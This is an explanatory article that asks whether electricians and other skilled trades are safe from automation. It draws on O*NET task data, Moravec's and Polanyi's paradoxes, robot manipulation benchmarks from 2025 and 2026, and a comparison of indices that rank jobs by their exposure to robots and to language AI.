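# Are Electricians and Other Skilled Trades Protected from Automation?

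## What electricians do and why their work is called safe

Electricians install, maintain and repair the wiring, lighting and control systems of buildings and machines. They held about 821,000 jobs in the United States in 2025, about two-thirds of them with electrical contractors, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* profile. Like plumbers, power-line workers, welders and carpenters, they work in a skilled trade, a manual occupation that takes years to learn, usually through an apprenticeship (paid training on the job combined with classes), and often requires a licence. As AI has moved into office work, people are commonly advised that these trades are safe from automation. The reasoning is that chatbots can't do physical work and robots work poorly in places that haven't been set up for them.

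### The advice and its critics

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, gave a well-known version of the advice on a podcast in June 2025. He said AI would need a long time to match people at physical manipulation, "so a good bet would be to be a plumber". NDTV's report on the interview also included his warning that AI could eventually surpass humans at virtually everything. Hinton was therefore claiming that AI would take over office work before plumbing.

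Employers tend to argue that trade jobs are safe because workers are needed. Mary Culler, president of Ford Philanthropy, the carmaker's charity, told a conference in November 2026 that "nothing is future-proof" but that many trades would still require a human on site. She gave the example of a car mechanic, who may use AI to help find a fault but then has to fix it by hand. At the same event, Linda Hubbard, chief executive of the workwear company Carhartt, argued that the country's demand for tradespeople would outpace any productivity gains from AI. Fore (2026) reported both remarks in *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’*. Neither speaker is neutral, since car mechanics are in short supply and Carhartt sells clothes to people who work with their hands.

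The chief executive of Neura Robotics, a robot maker, most flatly rejects the idea that electricians' work is safe, predicting in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* that machines will take over all physical work within two to five years.

Other critics accept that such robots may be far off but still doubt the advice. Reality Is Malleable's unsigned essay *Why Trades are Not Safe from AI and Robotics* argues that "task safety is not job safety". It predicts that office workers who lose their jobs to AI will crowd into trade schools and helper positions, which can worsen pay and conditions at the bottom of the trade even if every cable still needs a person to pull it. The essay gives no wage data to support this. Alter (2026), in *should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, worries about simpler wiring. Lighting and other devices can now run on low-voltage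 current through ordinary computer cable, which takes little skill to plug in and carries no risk of shock. A house wired that way would need fewer electricians, with less training, even without robots. Alter still regards plumbing as the trade most resistant to AI.

### Five kinds of electrical work

Electricians' work is more varied than most of these arguments imply. Vault, a careers publisher, gives the example of an electrician who wires a new housing project, rewires a factory and installs computer cabling in an office, all in one year.

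The US government keeps a database, O*NET, of the tasks and abilities that make up each occupation, and most studies of automation and jobs rely on it. O*NET OnLine's *Electricians* page lists 21 tasks and scores the importance of each out of 100. Two tasks share the top score of 91: working out from sketches or blueprints where the wiring should go, and placing conduit, the pipe that protects wires, inside walls and pulling the wires through it. In the accompanying survey, 96% of responding electricians said they used their hands continually or almost continually, and 93% described their job as "not at all automated". The scores measure only importance, so they don't show how much time electricians spend on each task.

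Roughing in means wiring a new building before the walls are closed. The electrician reads the plan, marks the place of each switch and socket, fastens boxes to the frame, drills through studs or bends conduit around obstacles, and pulls cable between the boxes and back to the panel. Nearly all of this is done by hand, much of it on ladders. The setting is fairly predictable for building work because drawings exist in advance, the same steps recur from room to room, and the wiring is within reach. For these reasons, the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes installation in new buildings as often less complicated than maintenance in old ones. The setting is still much less predictable than a factory line, since other trades change the floor from day to day and the frame does not always match the drawing.

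Fitting out begins once the walls are finished. The electrician connects the switches, sockets, lights and circuit breakers, then tests each circuit. The setting is more orderly than during roughing in, because the rooms are tidier and the same few devices recur dozens of times, but the handwork is finer. To connect one socket, a person strips several stiff wires, fixes each under its own terminal and folds the bundle back into a box not much bigger than a fist. O*NET OnLine lists near vision first among the trade's abilities and ranks finger dexterity well above the broader ability to move hands and arms quickly.

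An electrician looking for a fault in an old house starts out knowing little about the wiring. To trace a dead socket, the electrician tests it with a meter and, if there is no voltage, works back towards the panel, opening one box after another until the fault must lie between a live point and a dead one. Software can help with this reasoning, but getting the meter to each point is the hard part. The cable may run behind tiles, a previous owner may have added an undocumented joint, and the crawl space may leave no room to kneel. More than 99.5% of electricians must work in low postures, such as crouching or crawling, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* survey page for 2025. Old houses are the least predictable setting in the trade, and the amount of handwork varies with what the tests show. Even the sceptics at Reality Is Malleable expect residential repair to be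 one of the last kinds of work still done by people.

Industrial maintenance electricians work in factories, office blocks and plants. According to Vault, they inspect equipment, often on a fixed schedule, replace worn parts and repair machines that break down. The same person may look after the same machines for years, with manuals and wiring diagrams to hand, so the routine work is predictable, though breakdowns are not. Much of the job is handwork in control cabinets and around motors, and the rest is reading diagrams and using the software that runs the machines. Manufacturers employ only about 6% of American electricians, although contractors' staff also work in factories.

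Seven of the 21 tasks on the O*NET page for electricians appear to need little or no handwork: reading or sketching plans, laying out an installation, directing and training others, advising managers about hazards, estimating costs, keeping records, and keeping a licence current. Most of this work is predictable, and a computer can store much of the information involved. But the work is still tied to a place. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that employers routinely allowed telework for fewer than 0.5% of electricians, and someone who plans a rewiring usually has to look at the building first.

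Sakib, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers*, sorted 169 task statements from seven building trades, including electricians, and judged that 137 involved physical movement. They also labelled 643 small actions in 30 instructional videos. The largest group, 278, was moving and positioning things with the arm, and another 114 were problem solving, such as finding the right point to drill. Because workers alternate between thinking and handling within a single task, it is harder to give one to a machine and leave the other to a person.

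### Automating a task, automating a job, helping a worker

A task is one piece of work, such as pulling cable, and a job is all the tasks that one worker does. A machine automates a task by doing it from start to finish. An employer automates an electrician's job by having machines do every task in it, or by dropping or reassigning the tasks they cannot do, until no electrician remains. A tool such as a power drill can also help a worker do more while leaving the worker in charge of the task.

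Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, uses a plumber's visit to separate the tasks software can do from those it cannot. Software can answer the customer, suggest causes for the leak, book the appointment and prepare a quote, which saves office time. It cannot enter an unfamiliar building, reach a damaged pipe in a confined space and repair it safely, so a plumber still has to come.

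Help of this kind can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose an electrician spends six hours of an eight-hour day on handwork and two on planning and records, and software cuts the two hours to half an hour. The same work now takes 6.5 hours, so each electrician can do about 23% more of it. If customers want 23% more electrical work, employment stays the same. If they want only as much as before, contractors need about 19% fewer hours, even though electricians still do all the handwork. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general, so any judgement about whether a job is safe from automation should take demand into account.

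### The terms of the debate

Researchers try to measure a job's exposure to a technology, meaning how closely the job's tasks match what the technology can do or might do. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers are less exposed than people who could do their entire job remotely.

Readers can easily mistake exposure for a forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sort occupations into four levels, and the Bureau warns that a low level does not make an occupation safe from future technology. The categories do not distinguish AI that automates work from AI that helps workers. They also draw on studies that treat each task or ability as independent of the others, so they miss the bottleneck in Nordqvist's example, where the quote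 is worth nothing until somebody fixes the pipe. Most of the underlying studies concern language models, so they are a poor guide to robots.

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) built a measure for robots instead. They scored how closely 16 robot capabilities relate to the human abilities each occupation uses. They describe the result as an upper bound on where physical automation could reach. It doesn't account for whether today's machines work, what they cost or what the rules allow.

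An autonomous robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts without a person steering it. Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance. The two can look identical on film but have very different effects on jobs. A line worker who steers a robotic arm from the ground is out of danger and still employed, whereas an autonomous arm would need a supervisor at most.

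The places where robots work also differ in how predictable they are. A structured setting is orderly and predictable, like a factory line where each part arrives in the same position, while an unstructured setting varies, like a building site or an old house. Sartor and colleagues note that most robots of past decades were programmed machines for structured, repetitive tasks, largely in manufacturing. The five kinds of electrical work range between these extremes, with work in old houses the least structured.

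### What the claim consists of

"The trades are safe" is shorthand for several claims, and any of them could fail while the others held:

- Robots lack the skill. Handling and movement that people find easy are hard for machines, an observation that goes by the name of Moravec's paradox.
- Robots cost more. A machine that can do the work still has to do it for less than an electrician charges, including the cost of fitting it into the workplace.
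- Trained people are scarce, so employers compete for them.
- Rules keep machines out. Most American states require electricians to pass a test and hold a licence, and electrical codes govern the installation itself. A rule that makes a qualified person answer for the work does not necessarily forbid a machine to do part of it.
- Demand is growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 9% more electrician jobs between 2025 and 2035.

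These claims also pull against one another. Scarcity pushes wages up, and higher wages raise the price that a robot has to beat.

Long training protects electricians who are already qualified. An American electrician typically serves an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work in each. A laid-off accountant cannot become an electrician in a month, so the supply of competitors grows slowly. The essay at Reality Is Malleable says this holds for the top of the trade, but that the pressure will fall on apprentices and helpers.

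An employer may see the same years of training as an expense. Each new electrician has to be trained from the beginning, and Fore reports that fewer than half of apprentices finish. Once engineers have built a skill into a robot's control software, they can, at least in principle, copy it to a thousand more robots for very little money. A long apprenticeship therefore gives employers a reason to buy robots, but only if the skill still works in houses with different wiring, and only for tasks the robots can finish.

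## What makes skilled handwork hard for robots

The argument that electricians are safe from automation starts with the claim that robots lack the skill to do their work. Two old observations about people and machines give reasons to expect this, and engineers have since measured a good deal of what robots can and can't do with their hands.

### Moravec's paradox and Polanyi's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, surprises people because they find checkers harder than seeing or moving about. Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution, which has refined perception and movement in animals for roughly a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be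 less than 100,000 years old. People use the older skills so effortlessly that they underestimate how difficult they are.

Robots' athletic feats can obscure how hard handwork is for them. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that humanoids had beaten Usain Bolt's 100-metre record, but a machine specialised for sprinting may still fail at folding laundry. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, gave a reason at a conference covered by Gordon (2025) in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*. He contrasted a robot skipping down a pavement, which touches only the ground, with a person picking up a bottle, who watches what happens and continuously corrects the movement. Nearly all of an electrician's handwork involves contact that needs this kind of correction.

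The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that the paradox describes the problems AI researchers have found worth working on, but that it cannot predict what will be easy or hard.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." The economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain why computers had taken over work with set procedures but not work that needs judgement or adaptable hands. An experienced electrician can feel when a wire has seated properly under its terminal but would have trouble describing the pressure and angle, so a programmer has no rules to write. Apprentices learn this by watching and practising for years.

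Machines can now also learn from examples, which weakens Polanyi's paradox without removing it, because somebody has to supply the examples. Physical Intelligence builds robot foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data to control robots and then adjusted to particular tasks. Its paper *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. A model trained on text from the web therefore misses physical skill. On this account, Moravec's paradox is mostly due to a shortage of data. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the two explanations make different predictions. Handwork should get easier as recordings accumulate if the obstacle is a lack of data, but stay hard for a long time if the obstacle is the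 evolutionary age of the skills.

### Epoch AI's review of February 2026

Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed what autonomous robots could do in February 2026. They left out machines that follow a fixed script or a human operator, which excludes most of the industrial robots now at work. For each task they took the best robot they could find and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning its ability to use a learned skill on objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. They then put the task at one of five stages:

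- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of conditions.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and meet the industry's standards for safety and quality.

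Their five industrial tasks cover almost the whole scale.

| Task | Stage | Best reliability found | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No complete attempt | Not measured |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | No complete attempt; 100% for four rigid connectors at open ports | 27 seconds per connector |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | 83% for threading shoelaces through eyelets | 3 to 5 times slower than a person |
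| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | About 4 times slower than a person |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to a person's |

The PC task is the closest to an electrician's work. The robot has to connect at least three kinds of cable inside a standard case with the parts already mounted, and the computer has to start afterwards. Robots had plugged power, USB and network cables into a computer's front panel, and the Chinese battery maker CATL reported that its humanoids fitted connectors on flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability, at human speed. But those ports were exposed. Inside the case the robot can see little, its arm may not fit, and the cable has to go through narrow gaps, so Rivière and Denain kept the task at the second stage. A wall box in a finished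 room poses the same problems.

They were also wary of the small-part results, because robots had mostly shown each skill on the objects they trained with. Physical Intelligence's robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to them that it had trained on that lock. Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. A robot in Berkeley could hold a plank in position, but a person drove every screw, and the last plank needed special handles.

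Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stows goods ranging from books to bags of sweets, shows why warehouse tasks are easier for robots. The arm stays in one place, in a zone without people, and calls for help in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads heavy boxes, seems to work faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Companies can arrange a warehouse around such machines, so Epoch AI concludes that poor transfer to new settings is tolerable there. A building site keeps changing, which makes poor transfer unacceptable.

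### Hands and touch

Most robots learn handwork from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by teleoperation through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and engineers train a neural network to imitate the recordings. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a September 2025 post, the roboticist Benjie Holson wrote that the operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, gets no sense of touch, and has trouble doing more with the robot's fingers than opening and closing them. Holson guessed from videos that the resulting precision was about one to three centimetres, and thought the steering limited it more than the neural network did. That is precise enough for handling a towel but far too coarse for a terminal screw.

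Cameras substitute for touch better than Holson expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he described robots with a camera on the wrist, close to the fingertips. The camera shows the rubber fingertips bending and the object giving way, and the model infers the force from that. Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter and turned a key without force sensors. Touch sensors remain expensive and delicate, and Holson considers them far behind cameras.

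Robots can't detect every problem with a camera, though. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot trained to push cables into holes so that it could solder them. Cropping the camera image and supplying the hole's coordinates raised the success rate, but cables still often jammed, and the jams weren't visible in the camera images. The engineers added a load cell, a sensor that measures force. When it registers a jam, the robot pulls the cable back and tries again.

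Robots' results on tasks requiring fine contact were still uneven in September 2026. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot arm, put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Another Chinese outlet, DeepTech深科技, reported in *机器人开始学会“三思而后行”？* (2026) that a company working on dexterous hands had reached a 75% success rate on tasks such as screwing in a light bulb.

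Tools make the precision problem worse, because a small error at the grip grows along the length of the tool. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a robot driving a screw three millimetres wide with an electric screwdriver. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip and has to meet the screw to within a fraction of a millimetre. The company's general model could pick up the screwdriver but often failed at this last stage. The engineers left that model unchanged and added a small network that adjusts its movements. The network learns by reinforcement learning, which means practising on the real robot and reinforcing whatever succeeds. They applied the method to screwdriving, fastening zip ties, and plugging in network and power cables. It made the most precise stages up to three times faster, with as little as 15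 minutes of robot practice. A company blog post, *A Polish-founded robot that drives screws faster than humans*, reports that the robot went from 1.7 to 14 successful screws per ten minutes, and from 2.8 to 13 zip ties. Fourteen screws in ten minutes is one every 43 seconds, which is still slow for an electrician but a large gain from so little practice. The result came within weeks of Epoch AI's review.

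### Flexible cable and tight spaces

A robot can calculate the position of one end of a rigid plug from where it grips the other. A cable bends, twists and sags, so the position of its free end depends on its shape along the whole length. Routing a cable also takes several steps in the right order. *Distortion-Resilient Robotic Imitation Learning for Autonomous Cable Routing* (2026) explains that researchers have long used cable routing to test robot dexterity for these reasons. In one standard version, the robot threads a cable through three clips. An electrician wiring a room works through far more fixing points, including holes in studs.

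*WireCraft* (2026) tests robot-control programs on simulated tasks, including plugging in an Ethernet-style connector with 3 millimetres of clearance. It scores separately whether the connector comes within 2 centimetres of the socket and whether it goes in. Programs that receive exact positions from the simulator solve the task reliably, but programs that work from camera images often reach the socket and then fail to insert the connector. Inserting the connector is therefore harder than finding the socket, and a robot doing a real electrician's work would have only its own sensors to rely on.

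*FlexWAM* (2026) found the same weak point in tests on real robots, which included inserting network cables. Older methods misaligned the plug in 30% to 45% of trials. The new method relies on a side camera while the arm carries the cable and on the wrist camera during insertion. Its two versions misaligned the plug in 20% and 10% of trials, and missed the target by a wide margin in 20% and 15%, respectively. If no trial fell into both groups, even the better version failed about one time in four.

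Other results from 2026 are much better, but on narrower tasks. In *SymmGrid* (2026), a real robot arm learned to press a rope into a bracket on a table with 98% success after as little as 11 minutes of training. A small weight kept the rope taut, which removed much of the difficulty of handling cable. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a two-armed robot plugged in a charger in all 30 attempts and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop the control programs beforehand but took no part in the trials, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026).

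These results change Epoch AI's picture for single connections. A robot can now learn in minutes to make a particular connection reliably, as long as it can reach it. The reason the PC case scored so low still applies, because the robots in these experiments had a clear view from several cameras and room to move their arms. None of them had to run a cable through a wall or make a joint at the back of a crowded box.

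### The shortage of training data

If the paradoxes result from missing examples, it matters how much less training data robots have than language models. One of Meta's large language models was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets hold at most a million or so episodes, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). An episode records everything the robot saw and did during one attempt at a task. The million-episode dataset covers 150,000 tasks, while DROID, another well-known dataset, has 92,000 episodes but covers only 86 tasks.

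An episode holds far more information than a word, so a ratio of the two counts would be meaningless, and hours are a more useful measure. If an average episode lasts 20 seconds, the middle of Holson's range, a million episodes come to about 5,600 hours. An American electrician does 8,000 to 10,000 hours of paid work during an apprenticeship, and starts it with nearly two decades of practice at handling objects. The comparison is rough, because the million-episode figure dates from 2023 and some companies, such as Generalist AI, train on large collections of real robot data.

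Language models could be trained on text that was already on the web, but people have to make the training data for robots, usually by steering a robot by hand. Simulation is cheaper and safer. However, the Stanford review warns that simulators often miss the complexity of real settings and favour situations their designers prepared for, so they still need real recordings to keep them accurate. A simulation would include dust in a wall box, a stripped screw or brittle old insulation only if somebody thought to add it.

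### Transfer to new places

An electrician who can wire a socket in one house can wire one in the next. Epoch AI called this kind of transfer between settings the main bottleneck in robotics and advised readers not to assume a robot can do it unless a demonstration shows it. Holson told Scientific American that a robot that turns a sock inside out in a laboratory may fail with a different sock, on a different table or under different lighting. In his experience, each step towards generality takes about ten times more data.

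The best evidence of transfer in Epoch AI's review came from laundry and tidying. A Physical Intelligence model trained on data from around 104 homes could make beds and put away clothes in homes outside that data, though often not on the first try. The company's *π0.7* (2026), from April, went further. Engineers had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but the new model did part of the task after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The engineers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in the training data, along with some related open data. The same model folded laundry on a pair of industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings, and succeeded as often as expert human operators using those arms for the first time.

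Results are more sobering in simulation, where researchers can change the setting and count the failures. *MESA* (2026) tested three of Physical Intelligence's earlier models in a new simulated environment without retraining, and they completed between 0.2% and 1.8% of the intermediate steps. The low scores may partly reflect the difference between the simulator and the real robots the models learned on, and the researchers drew no conclusions about real performance. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reported scores between 7% and 37% for four general robot models on another simulated test, which the models had not trained for.

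Robot skills seem to transfer better to a different robot than to a different kind of task. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built a library of skills on four kinds of simulated robot and succeeded in 88.5% of attempts on them. With the same library, it succeeded in 74% of attempts on robots it had not used before. Transfer between robots is useful to an employer that owns several makes. An electrician's robot would more often need transfer between kinds of task, because the same robot would work in different buildings.

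### Speed

Epoch AI found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but did not consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, 20 hours of robot work equals 6.7 hours of human work, slightly less than a normal shift, and at a tenth it equals two hours. Long hours make up for slow work more easily in a warehouse that runs overnight than in an occupied flat, where people need to sleep, or on a building site where plasterers need the floor in the morning.

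Practice can close the gap between robots and people on a single movement. In Physical Intelligence's network-cable test, half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any demonstration by a human operator. The typical attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for the operators and 228 for the robot before practice. However, the operators were steering a robot, and a person plugging in the cable by hand would be harder to beat.

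General-purpose language models are slow robot controllers because they take time to compute each decision. In MESA, GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 13 times as long to respond as the simulated robot took to move. 机器之心 reported that an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra steer a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds. ACE-CaP-0 avoided the delay by having the AI write the program in advance, but its robot still needed 1.65 minutes on average to plug in a charger.

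### Fifty steps in a row

Laboratory success rates usually describe one short task, but trade work combines many, so a robot that looks almost perfect in a short film can be useless for a morning's work. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure spoils the job, then a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a 50-step job succeeds about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to about 95%, but for a 200-step job it is only about 82%.

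Long tasks show the same decline in practice. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 control robots, and it completed 87 of 182 manipulation tasks. In one test, it had to reach five goals in a row. Over ten runs, it reached at least one goal eight times, at least three goals four times, and all five once. If it had an independent 80% chance of reaching each goal, it would be expected to reach all five in about a third of runs. Ten runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference, but it fits the idea that mistakes leave things in a state that makes the next step harder.

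The calculation understates reliability when the robot can recover from its failures. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, a step that succeeds 99% of the time effectively succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the chance of finishing fifty such steps rises from 61% to 95%. The manufacturing robot that backs off when its load cell registers a jam gains reliability this way, without getting any better at the first attempt. Calling a person for help, as Vulcan does, has a similar effect. Failures also matter less when they don't affect later work. DYNA Robotics, one of the companies in Epoch AI's review, had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, which implies about five failed folds, none of which affected the next napkin.

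A robot can recover from some mistakes in electrical work, such as failing to put a wire into a terminal, by trying again. But it can't undo a hole drilled through a water pipe, and it won't retry a joint that it wrongly judges to be sound. A loose connection can pass a quick test and overheat months later, so a robot electrician would need to be good at checking its work as well as doing it.

### The case that the barrier is falling

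Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games are the best-known example of robots beating a specialist's expectations. The post proposed 15 everyday tasks, with bronze, silver and gold levels in five groups: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work. Holson picked tasks that would expose the weaknesses listed above, such as missing touch and low precision. For gold in the tools group, the robot had to find the correct key on a keyring dropped into its hand and turn it in a lock. Holson expected robots to complete the easiest tasks within a month or two and the hardest in a year or more. He separately guessed that hanging up a dress shirt would take three to ten years.

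By December 2025, about three months later, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks. It won gold in three groups and silver in the other two. Its engineers attributed both missing golds to the robot's hardware, because the gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. They hadn't treated this as a major project, and for most tasks they collected less than nine hours of data and adjusted their existing model. Holson cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

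The company's comparison with a simpler model is more informative than the medals. Its engineers gave the same task data to a standard model that processes images and text but has no earlier training on robots. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, while the robot foundation model succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way. Broad robot experience therefore made a few hours of new data much more useful, as the missing-data explanation of Moravec's paradox predicts. Epoch AI cites a larger comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, in which an adjusted general model matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks. If this continues, each additional skill should take less new data to teach than the one before, and an apprentice's long list of skills would offer less protection than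 it seems to.

Progress during 2026 also supports the optimists. The robotics company XDOF tests models on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%. Two months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 量子位. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt in the test. Other models had failed all 143 of their valid T-shirt attempts. Every model had struggled with flexible materials, and XDOF expects models to exhaust the test soon.

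There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Holson's rules gave a medal to the first robot shown completing a task in one uncut video, even if it took up to ten times as long as Holson had, so a medal shows that a task is possible but is little evidence of reliability. Physical Intelligence's robot also took its key from a table, which is easier than receiving it in the hand. At a 52% success rate, a robot would complete five such tasks in a row about 4% of the time. Gains on one test also may not carry over to a new one. A week after the Ember-0 result, 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, which opened with ten real workplace scenes such as making milk tea and running a till.

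The sceptics' position is nevertheless weaker than it was in 2024 or 2025, because robots can now handle flexible materials, use a screwdriver and plug in a cable. Sceptics can still point out that robots do these tasks one at a time, in places that people have prepared, and that nobody has yet shown a robot doing fifty of them in a stranger's house.

### A new flat and an old house

Fitting a socket in a new block of flats, after the walls are finished, takes roughly 15 steps, from finding the box to fitting the cover. If a robot got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete about 86% of sockets without help, and an electrician would have to fix five or six in a flat with 40. At 99.9%, it would be fewer than one per flat. These rates are assumptions, and no experiment described here includes stripping stiff wires or folding them into a box. But the job is orderly and repetitive,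 which suits the methods that improved most in 2026. Physical Intelligence's network-cable training took roughly two hours, including resets. In a large block, the same amount of practice on one type of socket would save many times that. One electrician could test the finished circuits and deal with the failures of several robots. The hard parts would be wires that spring back and joints that look sound but aren't.

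To trace the fault behind a dead socket in an old house, a robot has to get behind a wardrobe, open a box with painted-over screws, recognise wiring that may not follow any current convention, and hold a meter's probes against contacts a few millimetres across, even if software suggests where to test next. Then it has to do the same at the next box, which may be a different make. Epoch AI found that robots move around buildings far more reliably than they handle objects, but most of those robots work in fixed, mapped places, and their ability to cope with new buildings is largely untested.

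Every weakness measured above applies at once in that house. The setting is new, the space is tight, the cable is out of sight, and each step depends on the result of the last. Practice helps little, because the robot may never work on that box again and the old, brittle wire may break after a few attempts. Mistakes can also be expensive or dangerous, since parts of the circuit may be live. A robot could keep failing at this job for years after it became good at the work in the new flats, even though a customer would call both jobs fitting a socket.

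## Why rankings of exposed jobs disagree about the trades

Published rankings of job families put construction work first for exposure to robots, last for language AI, and near the bottom for automation in general. All three draw on O*NET. They disagree because each measures a different kind of exposure.

### Building an exposure index

An exposure index turns a job's description into a single number. Researchers first choose what to rate, usually tasks or abilities. O*NET lists about 19,000 tasks across some 900 occupations, and describes them all with the same 52 abilities, such as finger dexterity and near vision. Researchers rate each task or ability against a technology. Early studies used experts or patents to do this, and most recent ones use a language model. Researchers then weight the ratings, for instance by how long workers spend on each task, and add them up for each occupation.

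Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers rate tasks. Suppose an electrician spends 50% of the working week wiring new buildings, 30% finding and repairing faults, and 20% on plans, quotes and records. A researcher who counts every task that involves movement and handling would rate the job 80% exposed to robots. Now suppose robots could do the wiring, but only in a factory-like setting, and could do none of the repairs. A researcher who counts whatever robots can do in any setting would get 50%, while one who counts only what they can do in existing buildings would get zero. A researcher measuring exposure to chatbots would get 20%, from the paperwork.

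Four published indices show how much these choices matter. Sartor and colleagues (October 2026) rate how closely the abilities a job requires relate to the capabilities of robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, September 2026) rates what robots can do today. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) rates how automatable tasks are in principle. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts occupations by their exposure to AI, mostly language models.

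| Index | What it rates | Where hands-on trades come out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and colleagues | How 52 abilities relate to 16 robot capabilities | Construction is highest of 22 job families | Readiness, cost and rules |
| Anthropic | Whether a robot can do each task today, and in what kind of place | General repair is low | Cost, in the main score |
| Schaal | Four traits that make a task easy or hard for AI | Construction and maintenance are among the lowest | Today's capabilities and cost |
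| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Match with AI, using five outside measures | Low in several comparable rankings | Most of robotics |

### Robots and software give opposite rankings

Sartor and colleagues compared their robot scores with an index of exposure to language AI that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built from the same O*NET abilities. Both sets of scores are in standard deviations, so zero is the average occupation and +1 is well above average.

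Construction and extraction, the family that includes electricians, plumbers and carpenters, has the highest score of the 22 job families for exposure to robots (+1.12) and the lowest for exposure to language AI (−1.33). Installation and repair, which includes power-line workers, scores +0.92 for robots and −0.84 for language AI, and production, which includes welders, scores +0.98 and −0.80. Computer and mathematical jobs show the reverse pattern, at −1.11 and +1.45. The two rankings of families have a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean they were in exactly opposite orders.

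Tests of language models on real job tasks show a similar pattern. Matthias Mertens and colleagues (2026) had workers with relevant experience judge language models' answers to O*NET tasks. Sartor and colleagues took the share of each job family's tasks on which a model could save at least 10% of the time, and multiplied it by the share of answers the workers accepted. This gives 12% for construction and extraction and 52% for computer and mathematical jobs. The models were released between 2023 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But workers accepted between half and 69% of the answers in every family, so the gap comes almost entirely from the share of tasks on which a model could save that much time. Better answers would not raise that share much in a trade that is mostly handwork.

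The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories belong on the software side of this comparison. Nordqvist explains that the five outside measures include theoretical assessments and two measures based on people's actual exchanges with AI systems, matched to job tasks. Anthropic's index for language models also combines theoretical capability with real use. Records of use make the trades look unexposed whether or not AI could help with the work, because an electrician on a ladder isn't typing into a chatbot. Nordqvist notes that plumbers are near the bottom of several such rankings. Construction can still rank first for robots, because those rankings measure exposure to robots rather than software.

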